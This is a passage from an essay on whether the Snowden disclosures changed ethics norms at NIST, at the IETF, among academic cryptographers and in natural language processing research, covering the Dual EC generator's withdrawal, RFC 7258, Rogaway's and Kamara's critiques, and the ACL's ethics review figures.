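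The main account of the NSA's side comes from Richard George, a former technical director at the agency. In May 2014 George said that the agency had wanted the generator only for its own use and had been happy for others to choose their own points, which doesn't fit well with the certification rule. He also said that no critic had ever generated their own points and shown that the attack worked in real life. Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and others had posted a paper the month before that did this. They replaced P and Q in four versions of commercial and open-source software and attacked TLS, the protocol that protects web pages whose addresses begin with https. On a cluster of 16 processors, the attack took under three seconds against one version of BSAFE and about an hour against another. Against Microsoft's library it took between one and three hours, depending on how much traffic the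 attacker had seen.

### NIST withdraws the generator

On 10 September 2013, five days after the newspaper reports, NIST reopened the standard for public comment and recommended against using Dual EC in the meantime. On 19 September, according to an update to Cryptography Engineering's *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013), RSA warned developers not to use Dual EC, its own default. In April 2014 NIST (2014) removed the generator from the draft standard and told federal agencies to ask their suppliers whether they relied on it. NIST published the final revision in June 2015.

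The mathematics had not changed between August 2007 and September 2013, but there was now evidence of intent, and more people cared. NIST attributes the removal to the public's loss of confidence, and says that new parameters might have solved the technical problem. It also says that cryptographers spotted the weakness while the standard was still in development, and that the option of alternative points "initially mitigated" it. That is generous, since implementations that used alternative points could not be certified under the same standard. For this one rule, the strong claim about scandals holds up well, because NIST did not act on six years of published, correct and uncontested criticism but did act within a week of one newspaper story.

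The scandal also changed how NIST writes standards. An outside panel of seven experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, reviewed the records. The resulting report, the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), described procedural weaknesses, concluded that NIST must be able to reject the NSA's advice, and recommended hiring more cryptographers so that NIST could judge that advice for itself.

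In its reply, NIST (2015) promised to publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law forbade it. It put another $6 million into cryptography and related work, created an appeals process that covers procedure but not the content of a standard, and said it would rewrite its memorandum of understanding with the NSA. It finished the new procedures in March 2016 and committed to reviewing them every five years. The law still limited how independent NIST could become, because a statute requires it to consult the NSA, as NIST (2013) had pointed out after the first reports.

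The withdrawal of Dual EC has lasted well over five years. In September 2025 NIST published *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator Constructions* (2025), the last document in the series it had reopened twelve years earlier, and it had just begun planning a second revision of the generator standard. The approved generators use hash functions and block ciphers, and NIST has not restored any based on elliptic curves. Removing an algorithm from a standard doesn't remove it from every product, though. Bellovin mentions that Juniper, a maker of networking equipment, had used Dual EC in some products with different constants, and nobody has said publicly where those constants came from.

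### "Pervasive monitoring is an attack"

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers that writes the internet's technical protocols, had done nothing comparable to Dual EC, but anyone who could tap a line could read much of the internet's traffic. Participants talked informally about a response at a meeting in Berlin in July 2013, set up a mailing list in August and held a crowded plenary session in November. A workshop in London early in 2014 drew 150 engineers and had a waiting list.

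The Snowden documents led to RFC 7258, published in May 2014 in the numbered series that contains the internet's standards. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), as the RFC is titled, defines pervasive monitoring as widespread and often covert surveillance through the intrusive gathering of traffic, including data about who communicates with whom. It uses "attack" in a technical sense, to mean behaviour that subverts the intent of the people communicating without their agreement. The motive makes no difference, because a protocol cannot let in a well-meaning eavesdropper and keep out a criminal who does the same thing.

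People who write an IETF specification only have to be able to say, if asked, whether pervasive monitoring is relevant to their work and how they have considered it. They don't have to write a separate section about it, whereas USENIX Security has required a section on ethics in its papers since 2025. Farrell and Tschofenig concede that the IETF doesn't control whether anyone deploys what it designs. Even so, the final round of discussion ran to more than 1,000 emails. Most participants agreed with the message, but some objected to writing it into the IETF's official process.

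The message had a long history. In April 1995, when US export rules allowed only weak encryption in products sold abroad, an IETF meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, agreed to standardise the best security available regardless of national policies. The IETF's leadership published a statement on encryption in 1996 and a policy on wiretapping in 2000. Guidelines on privacy in protocol design came out in July 2013, too soon after the first Snowden story to be a response to it. The IETF also already knew of the technical weaknesses that the NSA exploited. But Farzaneh Badii, a human rights specialist and another of the four participants, writes that many engineers had believed that habitual mass surveillance was too expensive to be practical. The documents showed that these engineers were wrong about the cost, which seems to be the main way the documents changed their thinking.

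### From the declaration to encrypted traffic

Stephen Farrell, the remaining participant, was one of the IETF's security directors at the time. In Farrell and colleagues, Farrell describes what came next and links some protocols to the disclosures more closely than others. Farrell co-wrote RFC 7258 and isn't a neutral judge of its influence, but does give other causes where there were any.

| Change | Link to the disclosures | Later position |
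|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3, the successor to TLS 1.2 | Work began in 2014, mainly because of attacks on older versions; the decision to hide more of the opening exchange was a fairly direct result | The current version when Farrell wrote in 2023 |
| Encryption of DNS queries, which look up the address of a website | Began as a result of the disclosures | Standardised, but some network operators still had doubts in 2023 |
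| Encrypted Client Hello, which hides the first message a browser sends, including the site's name | Continues the effort to close leaks in TLS; depends on encrypted DNS | Proposed Standard since March 2026 |
| Encryption of email between servers | The documents showed attacks that relied on unencrypted email | Over 90 percent of such email by 2023 |
| A new encryption method for MPLS, a technique that carriers use to route traffic | One of several attempts to encrypt more | Failed for lack of interest |

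*TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), a standard that addresses one of the last privacy leaks in TLS, was published almost thirteen years after the first Snowden story. Farrell had listed it as unfinished work in 2023.

Web traffic changed the most. In 2013 the web was largely unencrypted, although HTTPS, the protocol for encrypting it, was already fairly usable. By 2020, between 95 and 99 percent of page visits in Google's Chrome browser used HTTPS, according to Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April*, and the share has levelled off since. Because this figure counts visits, busy sites affect it more than small ones. To address the remaining unencrypted visits, *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that Chrome would ask users for permission before their first visit to any public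 site without HTTPS, starting with version 154, due in October 2026.

It's hard to say how much of this rise the disclosures caused. Bellovin calls the spread of encryption the immediate and continuing reaction to them, but adds that the standards had long existed and only lacked adoption. One barrier was the certificate that a site needs to prove its identity, which was expensive and awkward to obtain. Let's Encrypt removed that barrier by issuing free certificates automatically from 2015. Farrell lists it among the activities the disclosures triggered, but its founders had started the project in 2012. Google also gave site owners a commercial reason to switch, because its search engine ranked unencrypted sites lower.

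The only numerical estimate of the effect is second-hand. In Slashdot's *10 Years After Snowden's First Leak, What Have We Learned?*, Snowden's lawyer, Ben Wizner, says that James Clapper, the former US Director of National Intelligence, publicly stated that the disclosures sped up the adoption of commercial encryption by seven years. Both men had an interest in a large number, Clapper to stress the damage to intelligence work and Wizner to stress the benefit to the public. Taken literally, the estimate would mean that without Snowden the web would have reached its 2020 level of encryption in about 2027. Even this generous estimate is consistent with the weaker claim that the disclosures sped up a change that was already coming. Badii takes a similar view of the protocols, arguing that the revelations helped settle technical hesitations sooner but did not prompt all of the work.

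Engineers also applied the new norm more narrowly than it was written. RFC 7258 explicitly covers commercial tracking, as "legal but privacy-unfriendly" monitoring. Farrell considers many advertising schemes egregious examples of pervasive monitoring and admits that the technical community hasn't treated them as attacks. One explanation Farrell offers is that engineers were really annoyed at the NSA but are much less annoyed at the large companies that employ them. The disclosures also did little to restrain the NSA. Schneier doubts that its surveillance is any less aggressive than it was in 2013, although it cancelled a few programmes.

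Distrust of the NSA has lasted, but unevenly. In October 2025, the title of a mailing-list thread accused the agency of packing IETF working groups with supporters of weakened standards. In that thread, Farrell (2025, *NSA up to their old tricks*) agreed with another participant that the NSA had harmed its own interests. Farrell was also amazed that so many academic cryptographers had been "ok with" the competition NIST ran, soon after the Dual EC affair, to choose encryption that could withstand quantum computers.

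## Academic cryptographers after Snowden

University cryptographers had no standard to withdraw or protocol to rewrite, so any change in their ethics norms after the Snowden disclosures should show up in what they said publicly, which problems they chose and whose money they accepted. They spoke publicly within a year, but there is much less evidence about their choice of problems and funding.

### The open letter and the Copenhagen resolution

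On 24 January 2014, 53 researchers published *An Open Letter from US Researchers in Cryptography and Information Security* (2014). The signatories included Ron Rivest and Niels Ferguson, one of the two Microsoft cryptographers who had shown how a back door in Dual EC would work. Camp, another signatory, told a cryptography mailing list in *FYI; letter against mass surveillance* (2014) that the group covered a wide range of expertise so that nobody could dismiss the letter as narrow, uninformed or partisan.

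The signatories deplored mass surveillance and the covert weakening of security standards. They wanted the US government to open its surveillance programmes to public scrutiny and to resist deploying them before it had sound controls. They also accepted that every country must be able to pursue terrorists and criminals. They addressed all their requests to the government and made no promises about their own research. They signed as individuals, not on behalf of their universities.

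Still, public protest was unusual for this group. Matthew Green, another signatory, wrote in Cryptography Engineering's *A letter from US security researchers* (2014) that academics' relationship with the NSA had always been complicated, but its public side had been generally positive until 2013. He didn't expect one letter to change anybody's mind about surveillance.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the field's main conferences, took a position that May, when its members met in Copenhagen during Eurocrypt, its European conference. According to the minutes (IACR, 2014), they spent most of an hour and a half on open-access fees, page limits and peer review. Then Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, who had helped to organise the open letter, spoke from the floor. He pointed out that the association's charter committed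 it to serving the public welfare, and said the community had been wrong not to publicly condemn mass surveillance. He proposed a short statement, and the members accepted it unanimously.

The statement, which is still on IACR's website as the "Copenhagen Resolution", says that the membership "repudiates mass surveillance and the undermining of cryptographic solutions and standards". The members also called for faster research on techniques that protect privacy from governments and companies. The resolution went further than the open letter because it covered corporate surveillance and gave researchers something to do. But the members attached no budget, deadline or conference rule, so anyone could vote for it without changing their own work. Even the IETF's mild rule on pervasive monitoring requires more of authors. The vote was unanimous, but the meeting was fairly small, since the largest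 show of hands in the minutes that day was 57.

The following April, at a meeting in Sofia, a member asked whether the association should thank Snowden. About 30 people favoured a statement, one opposed it and the rest abstained (IACR, 2015). The treasurer had warned that the membership would need to hold a formal vote, but the minutes record none. Members were apparently more willing to condemn surveillance than to honour Snowden for exposing it.

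### Rogaway's argument

The fullest case that the field itself had to change came in December 2015, when Rogaway gave an invited lecture at the IACR's Asiacrypt conference in Auckland. Rogaway (2015), in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, the essay that went with it, complained that most cryptographers seemed to feel the disclosures didn't implicate them. The argument has four premises:

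1. Scientists' work changes society for better or worse, and outsiders struggle to understand it. Scientists therefore have a duty to promote the social good as well as to avoid doing harm.
2. Cryptography determines who can do what, and who can find out what. It rearranges power, so it is political even if its author has no political aims.
3. Mass surveillance is a grave harm to society as a whole, because it makes dissent dangerous, and social progress is unlikely without dissent.
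4. Cryptographers could have done more against it. They neglected the problem because of the culture of their field, and its technical difficulty doesn't go far to explain the neglect.

If all four hold, the field has failed, and it needs a different culture to do better.

Rogaway's clearest example of the second premise is identity-based encryption. In ordinary public-key encryption, Bob makes his own secret key and publishes a matching public one. Identity-based encryption conveniently lets Alice use Bob's email address as his public key, but a central authority issues his secret key. The authority holds everybody's keys, so it can read everybody's messages, as can any government that pressures it into cooperating. Researchers call the authority a "private key generator" and treat it in their papers as one more algorithm, which hides the fact that users now have to trust it. By contrast,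 conventional encryption tends to favour ordinary people, because it is cheap and anyone can share it.

The fourth premise is the one a sceptic would attack, and Rogaway offers some evidence for it. In 1981 the cryptographer David Chaum published a method for hiding who is writing to whom. The sender encrypts a message in several layers and passes it through a chain of relays. Each relay removes one layer, waits for a batch of messages and sends them on in a different order, so that someone watching the network can't match senders to recipients. A year later Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a rigorous mathematical definition of secure encryption. By October 2015 Google Scholar listed 4,481 citations for Chaum's paper and 3,818 for theirs.

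Rogaway then looked at the ten most cited papers that cite each one. Those citing Goldwasser and Micali had appeared almost entirely at the leading conferences on cryptography, security and theoretical computer science, and those citing Chaum had appeared at none of the same venues. Cryptographers had quickly taken up secure multiparty computation, in which several people compute a joint result without revealing their inputs, though Rogaway considers it harder to formalise than Chaum's problem. This suggests that difficulty in stating Chaum's problem precisely was not why they avoided it.

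Twenty papers are a small sample, and a list of venues can't show why researchers chose their problems. But the comparison shows that protecting metadata, which the Snowden documents made seem urgent, had been an open research problem for 32 years.

### Problems and money

Rogaway told cryptographers to choose problems for their social value, to write fewer papers, and to think of ordinary people as the ones they were working for. His own examples include "bigkey" cryptography, developed with Mihir Bellare and Daniel Kane, which assumes that a spy has already broken into the computer and wants to smuggle out the secret key. The defence is to make the key enormous, from megabytes to terabytes, so that nobody can copy it out unnoticed. To keep this fast, the software reads only a small part of the key each time:

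1. It picks a random number R.
2. It hashes R to get a list of positions in the big key.
3. It reads the bits at those positions and hashes them together with R to produce an ordinary short key.

A spy who has extracted information amounting to half of the big key still has to guess the bits at positions newly chosen for each use. According to Rogaway, about 820 positions are enough to make this as hard as breaking a standard 128-bit key.

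Rogaway's advice on military funding was to "think twice, and then again". He went by hand through the proceedings of CRYPTO, the association's flagship conference, looking at papers that acknowledged outside US funding. The share that named the Department of Defense was under 15 percent from 2000 to 2010, 25 percent in 2011 and 65 percent from 2012 to 2015. He also had a personal reason for suspicion. In 1996 the NSA had tried to stop the National Science Foundation from giving him a grant, and he found out only because the foundation's programme manager refused and told him.

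The count shows how much American cryptographers had come to depend on military money. It can't show how they reacted to Snowden, because the rise began in 2011 and the last group of years includes time both before and after the disclosures. One likely cause of the rise is a change in what the military wanted to fund. Rogaway quotes a funding note, which he describes as fairly typical, that names a DARPA programme on computing with encrypted data. He suspects that such funding suits the government because it keeps clever people on speculative theory and away from sensitive topics. That is possible, but he has no direct evidence that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, or any other part of the government intended this.

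### The objections

Rogaway argues that cryptography becomes political when somebody builds a system with it. Many cryptographers would answer that mathematics is neutral, and Rogaway quotes Schneier's line that "math has no agency". He grants part of this, since the same encryption that protects a dissident can also stop customers from copying a film off their own devices.

Rogaway tested this on differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to a database's answers so that they reveal very little about any one person. The usual set-up trusts whoever holds the database and treats the people who query it as the adversary, which Rogaway thinks is backwards. Ilya Mironov, a specialist in the technique, replied that a company could treat its own analysts as the adversary, and that in another version people keep their own data. Rogaway accepted this, but predicted that organisations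 would almost always choose to hold the data centrally, because that is efficient and they want the data. He may well be right about how organisations behave, but that doesn't refute Mironov's narrower point that the mathematical definition leaves open who benefits.

Others could say that cryptographers always knew their work was political. Whitfield Diffie, who with Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, testified that he took up the subject because he worried about privacy. The mathematician Neal Koblitz has described the founding of the CRYPTO conference in 1981 as an act of defiance. Rogaway agrees about the founders but complains that later academics stripped the politics out. He also lists 14 cryptographers who had worked on practical privacy long before it was fashionable. All of this fits the weaker claim about scandals, since the norm Rogaway wanted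 already existed as a minority tradition and the disclosures gave it a bigger audience.

A different objection places the failure outside cryptography. *On Phillip Rogaway's The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2016), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, raised the possibility that computer security had failed instead, or that good research had never reached products, though the blogger tended to side with Rogaway. One reader replied that there was very little technology to transfer into products, even though cryptographers had been telling funders and the press that they were solving pressing security problems. Another, who was following the FBI's court case to make Apple help unlock a terrorist's iPhone, asked what use a theory is if the law forbids anyone to build what it describes.

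On that view surveillance is a matter for law, and the open letter's signatories had acted on a similar view when they addressed the government. Rogaway concedes much of this, writing that against agencies that stockpile software flaws and influence standards bodies, "cryptography alone will be an ineffectual response". He proposes the modest goal of making surveillance more expensive. This answers the objection reasonably well, because a higher cost limits what an agency can do whether or not legislators act.

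The best objection to Rogaway's essay is that it's hard to foresee which cryptographic work will prove useful. Alin Tomescu reread the essay ten years later and, in his blog post *Reflecting on the moral character of cryptographic work*, questioned its category of "crypto-for-crypto", meaning work that helps only cryptographers. In 1986 a critic could have said that of zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing why it is true. By 2025 they were protecting the privacy of digital payments. Rogaway was also scathing about the excitement over fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, and Apple has since used it. Researchers who follow his advice on choosing problems therefore have to guess decades ahead, and he guessed wrong at least once. Tomescu also suggests that cryptocurrency companies have given cryptographers a way to avoid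 military money, which Rogaway didn't foresee either.

### What cryptographers worked on afterwards

Some research did respond directly to the disclosures. At CRYPTO 2014 Bellare, Kenneth Paterson and Rogaway analysed what happens if an agency secretly replaces the encryption program on someone's computer with a doctored one. Many encryption schemes mix in a random value and send it along with the message. A doctored program can send a disguised copy of the secret key in its place, and only the agency can tell the difference. The researchers found that an attacker could easily subvert almost all schemes in which sender and receiver share a key, but that resistant schemes were also easy to design. Adam Young and Moti Yung had described this kind of attack in 1996, so, as with Dual EC, the idea was in print long before the scandal gave people a reason to pursue it.

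In 2015 a team of 14 researchers published the Logjam attack, which exploits many servers' use of the same mathematical parameters. After one very large computation on those parameters, an attacker can break individual connections with little further work. The method is well suited to a wealthy intelligence agency. The same year Henry Corrigan-Gibbs, Dan Boneh and David Mazières presented Riposte, a system for publishing a leaked document anonymously even when somebody is monitoring the network. They supplied definitions, proofs and working software, a combination that Rogaway calls rare.

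The largest practical gain in private messaging came mostly from outside academic cryptography. By late 2015 about a billion people had encrypted messages through WhatsApp, using a protocol by Moxie Marlinspike and Trevor Perrin of Open Whisper Systems, a software group. The protocol hides what people write, but it doesn't solve Chaum's problem of hiding who is talking to whom.

These examples don't show that the field as a whole shifted. That would require comparing the topics and funders of papers at the same conferences before and after 2013. Rogaway's hand count covers only funders and stops in 2015, when the military share was at its highest. That year, he thought the community had embraced privacy work less than he would like.

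Researchers faced consequences in one case. In 2014 the operators of Tor, the anonymity network, disclosed an attack on its users by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who allegedly passed data to the FBI. Rogaway reports that the university and the researchers were publicly shamed. But the Tor Project's complaint probably owed little to Snowden. It was that the researchers had endangered strangers without consent, an objection that security researchers had been making to each other since the botnet disputes of the 2000s.

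Tomescu's career shows how a change of heart can fade. The essay reassured him as a graduate student, and he worked on distributing the public keys needed for encrypted messaging. He then joined a company's research laboratory where, by his own cheerful account, the joy of solving puzzles distracted him.

### Kamara and the question of who benefits

In August 2020 Seny Kamara of Brown University gave a keynote at CRYPTO. He told the audience he was there because of the killings of Ahmaud Arbery, Breonna Taylor and George Floyd, according to Brown CS News' *Seny Kamara Keynotes CRYPTO 2020 With "Crypto For The People"* (2020). Kamara was judging the field seven years after Snowden's disclosures, but the killings prompted his talk.

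In his slides for *Crypto for the People*, Kamara disputed what he called the pipeline argument, that research reaches ordinary people through companies and governments. He objected that technology companies have a poor record on privacy and don't serve all their users equally, while the NSA, the FBI and the US immigration enforcement agency (ICE) spend money and political capital on eroding privacy. He argued that academics don't correct for this, because they count it as success when a company adopts their work. He had spent eight years at Microsoft Research and about ten in universities, and found the two much alike.

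Kamara's main historical example is Operation Vula, a communication system that the African National Congress built in the 1980s to link its exiles with operatives inside South Africa. One of its designers, Tim Jenkin, turned to the cryptographic literature and found "an arcane science for bored mathematicians". The team learned a few techniques from it and built its own system, which ran undetected until the early 1990s and carried messages to Nelson Mandela in prison. Kamara asked whether activists should still have to solve their own cryptographic problems.

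Kamara also described the kind of work he wanted. California's police kept a database of 88,000 supposed gang members, 85 percent of them Black or Latino men. Auditors in 2015 checked 100 entries, found 13 people who should not have been there, and could not find support for 131 of the 563 pieces of evidence. He and four colleagues had designed a database that automatically erases old records unless a judge authorises keeping them. He admitted that it was slow and incomplete, and that no police force would adopt it voluntarily.

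Kamara and Rogaway are both known as critics, but they agree less than that suggests. Rogaway had objected to privacy research that accepts mass collection and tries to limit the misuse, citing a 2014 paper by Kamara on restructuring the NSA's metadata programme. Kamara thought that the cypherpunks, activists who have defended personal freedom with encryption software since the late 1980s, worried about intelligence agencies and had little to offer people who fear the police or white supremacists. The Snowden documents had drawn cryptographers' attention to one adversary, as they had the IETF's.

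Kamara didn't think much had changed afterwards. In the abstract for a follow-up talk, *Crypto for the People (part 2)*, Kamara (2022) still held that research supports the powerful and neglects the disenfranchised. In *Cryptography from Roots to Fruits*, Kamara and Rosenbloom (2023) asked a conference in Quito what cryptography is for. Rosenbloom, in *Cryptography and Collective Power*, concluded from qualitative studies and historical cases that cryptography research largely reproduces existing power structures. Rosenbloom recommended starting from the needs of a particular community instead of an imagined average user.

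The 2020 talk did have one organisational result, a workshop on the social side of cryptography called ReCAP. Alishah Chator, a doctoral student, wrote to Kamara after the talk and went on to found the workshop with two other young researchers, Leah Rosenbloom and Lucy Qin. After its 2024 meeting, Kamara wrote in *Contextualizing Cryptography* that most computer scientists still do research for the sake of hard problems. He guessed that most of his readers had never discussed the purpose of research with a colleague or an adviser. This is only a guess, and people who campaign for a change are perhaps the most likely to find that it hasn't happened. But ReCAP's founders had to create a separate venue for these discussions ten years after the Copenhagen resolution, which suggests that the main conferences had not made much room for such conversations.

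Distrust of the NSA has outlasted any change in research habits. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (December 2026), Soghoian wrote that much of the cryptographic community still regards the agency as a malicious actor, while academic cryptographers had said little about weaknesses in deployed encryption that AI companies had reported to the government.

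## Language-processing research after Snowden

Natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to analyse or produce human language, had at least as much reason as cryptography to react to the Snowden disclosures, because its software can sort and interpret the messages that surveillance collects. The field adopted most of its ethics rules after 2013, but the people who started its ethics debate mostly gave reasons other than the disclosures, and the rules mostly deal with problems other than surveillance.

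### Why the claim is plausible

An agency that taps cables collects far more than its staff can read or listen to. Speech recognition turns phone calls into text, which other programs can search by content as well as by keyword.

Entity linking works out which person, place or organisation a name refers to. In a contest run by NIST, a program receives a name and a document that contains it, and must return the matching entry in a database or report that there isn't one. *Big Brother liest, denkt und wirkt mit*, Strube's slides for a public talk in 2017, illustrates this with a biologist called Aldecoa who catches a crocodile in Florida. The database lists a Spanish author and a footballer named Aldecoa, so the program should report that the biologist has no entry. An analyst could use the same method to separate a suspect from everyone else with the same name.

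Author profiling infers facts about people from what they write. Strube gives the example of a tweet whose author calls the physicist Paul Dirac a boyhood hero and is glad to have met him once. The author is probably a man, and no longer young, since Dirac died in 1984. By 2011 researchers were studying how to infer gender, age, ethnicity, economic circumstances and political views from such posts.

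The US Department of Defense also paid for much of the field's growth. According to Strube, American funding moved from universities to companies and special government laboratories in the 1970s, and the department began supporting NLP again in the 1980s. From 1987 it organised contests in extracting information from text, and in the 2000s it funded multilingual systems, with an emphasis on Arabic. A history of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society, found that a series of DARPA-funded workshops had shaped the field in the 1990s.

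### A professor who cited Snowden

Michael Strube, who heads the NLP group at the Heidelberg Institute for Theoretical Studies (HITS), connected the Snowden disclosures to his own field. In October 2013, four months after the first Snowden article, he began a seminar at Heidelberg University on the opportunities and dangers of language processing. In the syllabus, *Chancen und Gefahren automatischer Sprachverarbeitung*, Strube (2014) asked whether computational linguists were becoming the atomic physicists of the 21st century, and how free research can be when industry and the military pay for so much of it. The reading list included a June 2013 news item from *Science* on the surveillance dispute, as well as articles from an older debate about military funding, going back to 1972.

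Strube mentioned Snowden in the 2017 slides, though the syllabus doesn't. He wrote that since Snowden we have known that the information internet companies hold about users also reaches the NSA and other agencies. He also quoted a paper from a workshop held in Atlanta on 13 June 2013, a week after the disclosures began. The paper described a program that tracked how opinions shift in a discussion, and suggested building it into an automated chatroom participant that would change people's attitudes.

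Strube advised researchers to think about misuse before starting a project, to question funding programmes instead of chasing them, and to talk to colleagues, students and the public. He listed his own funders, none of them military, and ended with tips on browsing the web without leaving traces. HITS's *ACM Symposium 2018* (2018) announced another of his talks on "the dark side of NLP".

In July 2014, a working group at a German seminar on computational humanities discussed how to work in AI or computational linguistics after Snowden's revelations, and some of its members later published a call to action. The disclosures therefore drew a response from some people who worked with language data, but the founding documents of the wider debate are better evidence of whether they changed the field.

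### Hovy and Spruit

Later accounts of NLP's ethics debate regularly cite *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing* (Hovy and Spruit, 2016). Dirk Hovy, an NLP researcher in Copenhagen, and Shannon Spruit, who worked on the ethics of technology in Delft, searched the ACL's online archive for words beginning with "ethic" and got three results: a 2002 panel discussion, a book review, and a 2014 paper on documenting datasets. That count probably understates the field's concern with ethics. In *Yes, We Care!*, the French researchers Fort and Couillault (2016) noted that many NLP papers raise ethical concerns without saying so in the title or keywords.

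Hovy and Spruit gave three main reasons for starting a discussion of ethics in NLP. First, NLP researchers had mostly used newspapers and novels, whose authors the research was unlikely to affect, but they now used social media posts by living people whom the results could affect. Second, the 2014 outcry over Facebook's experiment on users' emotions suggested that data science was affecting people in real time. Third, they thought that public discussion of AI either dismissed it or exaggerated its dangers, and they wanted practitioners to "take back the initiative".

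"The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing" (2016), by Dirk Hovy and Shannon Spruit, does not name Snowden, and it deliberately sets privacy aside because the issue is not specific to the field. Most of the paper is about unfairness. Programs trained on one group's language perform worse for others, such as young people and ethnic minorities. A wrong guess about a user's age may be merely amusing, but the same error rate would be much harder to accept for religion or sexual orientation. Hovy and Spruit therefore proposed asking "would a false answer be worse than no answer?"

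Hovy and Spruit discuss surveillance only towards the end of their article, under dual use, the fact that the same research can serve helpful and harmful purposes. Methods for identifying who wrote a historical text can also expose an anonymous dissident, and programs that decode slang can help censors. Hovy and Spruit then mention the DARPA workshops and the scholars who refuse military money. The article's clearest link to Snowden is indirect, through its citation of Rogaway's essay on cryptographers' moral responsibilities.

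Another apparent link is mistaken. Hovy and Spruit cited "Strube, 2015" as an example of earlier discussion, but that chapter, *It Is Never as Simple as It Seems*, is by Michael Strube of Washington University in St. Louis, not the Heidelberg professor of the same name. It opens with a class on research methods. Hovy and Spruit may have confused the two men.

Hovy, Spruit and the Heidelberg Strube worked together the following year, when they organised the field's first ACL workshop on ethics with Margaret Mitchell, Emily Bender and Hanna Wallach. It was held in Valencia in April 2017. According to HITS's *The Dark Side of Natural Language Processing* (2017), Strube told a newspaper that very few people knew how well programs could analyse unstructured data, and he wanted computational linguistics to meet the standards of medical research. The 13 abstracts in Hovy, Spruit and colleagues (2017),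 *Proceedings of the First ACL Workshop on Ethics in Natural Language Processing*, cover such matters as stereotypes in datasets, medical records, and YouTube captions that were less accurate for women and for Scottish speakers, but none mentions intelligence agencies. With Strube among the organisers, contributors could have expected the workshop to be open to papers on surveillance.

### The French group and the pay of crowd workers

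In France the debate grew out of a labour dispute. NLP researchers often pay people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to label text. From 2010 Gilles Adda, Joseph Mariani, Karën Fort and others criticised the very low pay. They also criticised the lack of a clear legal relationship between workers and the people who set the tasks, which left workers unable to take an abusive employer to court.

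This led some of them to help write the Ethics and Big Data Charter, a form on which a dataset's makers record where it came from, its legal status and any requirements specific to its content. The 2014 paper that Hovy and Spruit found in the archive was about this charter. Few people filled in the form, but Fort and Couillault found that talking about it got researchers interested in ethics. About 60 people came to a study day in November 2014, and a workshop followed in 2015.

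Fort, Adda and Cohen (2016), in *Éthique et traitement automatique des langues et de la parole*, attributed the growing interest in the ethics of language and speech processing to committed individuals and a wider movement. They thought the movement was probably due in large part to the ethics requirements in the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme and to worry about recent progress in AI, citing the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI as a sign of that worry. They did not list Snowden among the causes.

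There are some hints of Snowden's influence. Fort and Couillault wrote that the 21st century had brought major threats to citizens' privacy in which NLP played a central role, and they asked researchers whether they knew how to blow the whistle on a serious ethical breach. Some people who read that question in 2015 probably thought of Snowden. But some respondents' comments showed that they took it to be about colleagues' behaviour, while Fort and Couillault had meant official reporting procedures.

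The group also knew that researchers had publicly warned in 2003 about courts relying on programs that identify speakers by voice. Fort and colleagues described the resulting dilemma. Researchers can avoid such a topic and let others abuse it, or they can work on it to show its limits and risk having their results misused.

### The surveys of 2015

Fort and Couillault ran two anonymous online surveys, which give the best picture of opinion in the field two years after the disclosures. The first, in French, ran from 23 June to 30 July 2015 and received 102 complete answers. The second, an international survey that opened on 8 September, received 200. Fort and Couillault advertised both on professional mailing lists.

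| Question | French survey (102) | International survey (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Had refused a project on ethical grounds | 40.2% | 23.5% |
| Felt responsible for uses of their work | 40.2% fully, 34.3% shared with the team | 52.5% |
| Wanted ethics among the topics in calls for papers | 59.8% | 77.0% |
| Had a class on ethics in their teaching programme | 14.7% | 19.0% |

The gap in refusals is smaller than it looks because the French survey asked whether people had refused or limited a project, while the international one asked only about refusal. Fort and Couillault suggest that the gap also arose because European funders made applicants assess the ethics of their own proposals. The figures on responsibility aren't directly comparable either, since the French survey offered several kinds of "yes" and its answers add up to more than 100 percent. In the international survey, 44.5 percent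 said they were not responsible for how others used their programs.

People who care about ethics are more likely to answer a survey about it, and Fort and Couillault admit that their questions leaned towards greater concern. They compared the 200 answers with the ACL conference's roughly 1,000 annual participants, but a self-selected fifth of the community is not a representative sample. The bigger problem for judging Snowden's effect is that there was no earlier survey to compare with. Neither survey included a question about intelligence agencies or why people had turned projects down, so a researcher who refused defence money because of the NSA would have given the same answer as one who refused to underpay crowd workers.

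### The ACL's rules

In March 2020 the ACL adopted the ACM's code of ethics. EMNLP, one of the ACL's main conferences, was the first to apply it, later that year. Its two ethics chairs, Fort and Hovy, became involved only after ordinary reviewing had ended. They examined 15 papers, and the conference rejected six on ethical grounds.

Fort and Bender then ran a larger process for the 2021 conference of NAACL, the ACL's North American chapter. They recruited 38 ethics reviewers from 22 countries and let nobody review a paper from their own country, to protect reviewers from reprisals. Ordinary reviewers flagged 156 papers, about 8 percent of submissions. After the chairs removed flags without a good reason, 113 papers went to the ethics reviewers. Of the 30 that still had a chance of acceptance, the chairs recommended accepting 11, accepting 15 on conditions and rejecting four. In its account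 of the process, NAACL described the aim as mainly educational and called a punitive approach counter-productive, much as the ACM had done when it rewrote its code in 1992.

Ethics chairs have recorded what happened at later meetings in ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*. These are some of the fuller entries:

| Conference | Papers flagged | Papers given ethics review | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
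|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 |
| ACL 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 | 4 |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 (European chapter) | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

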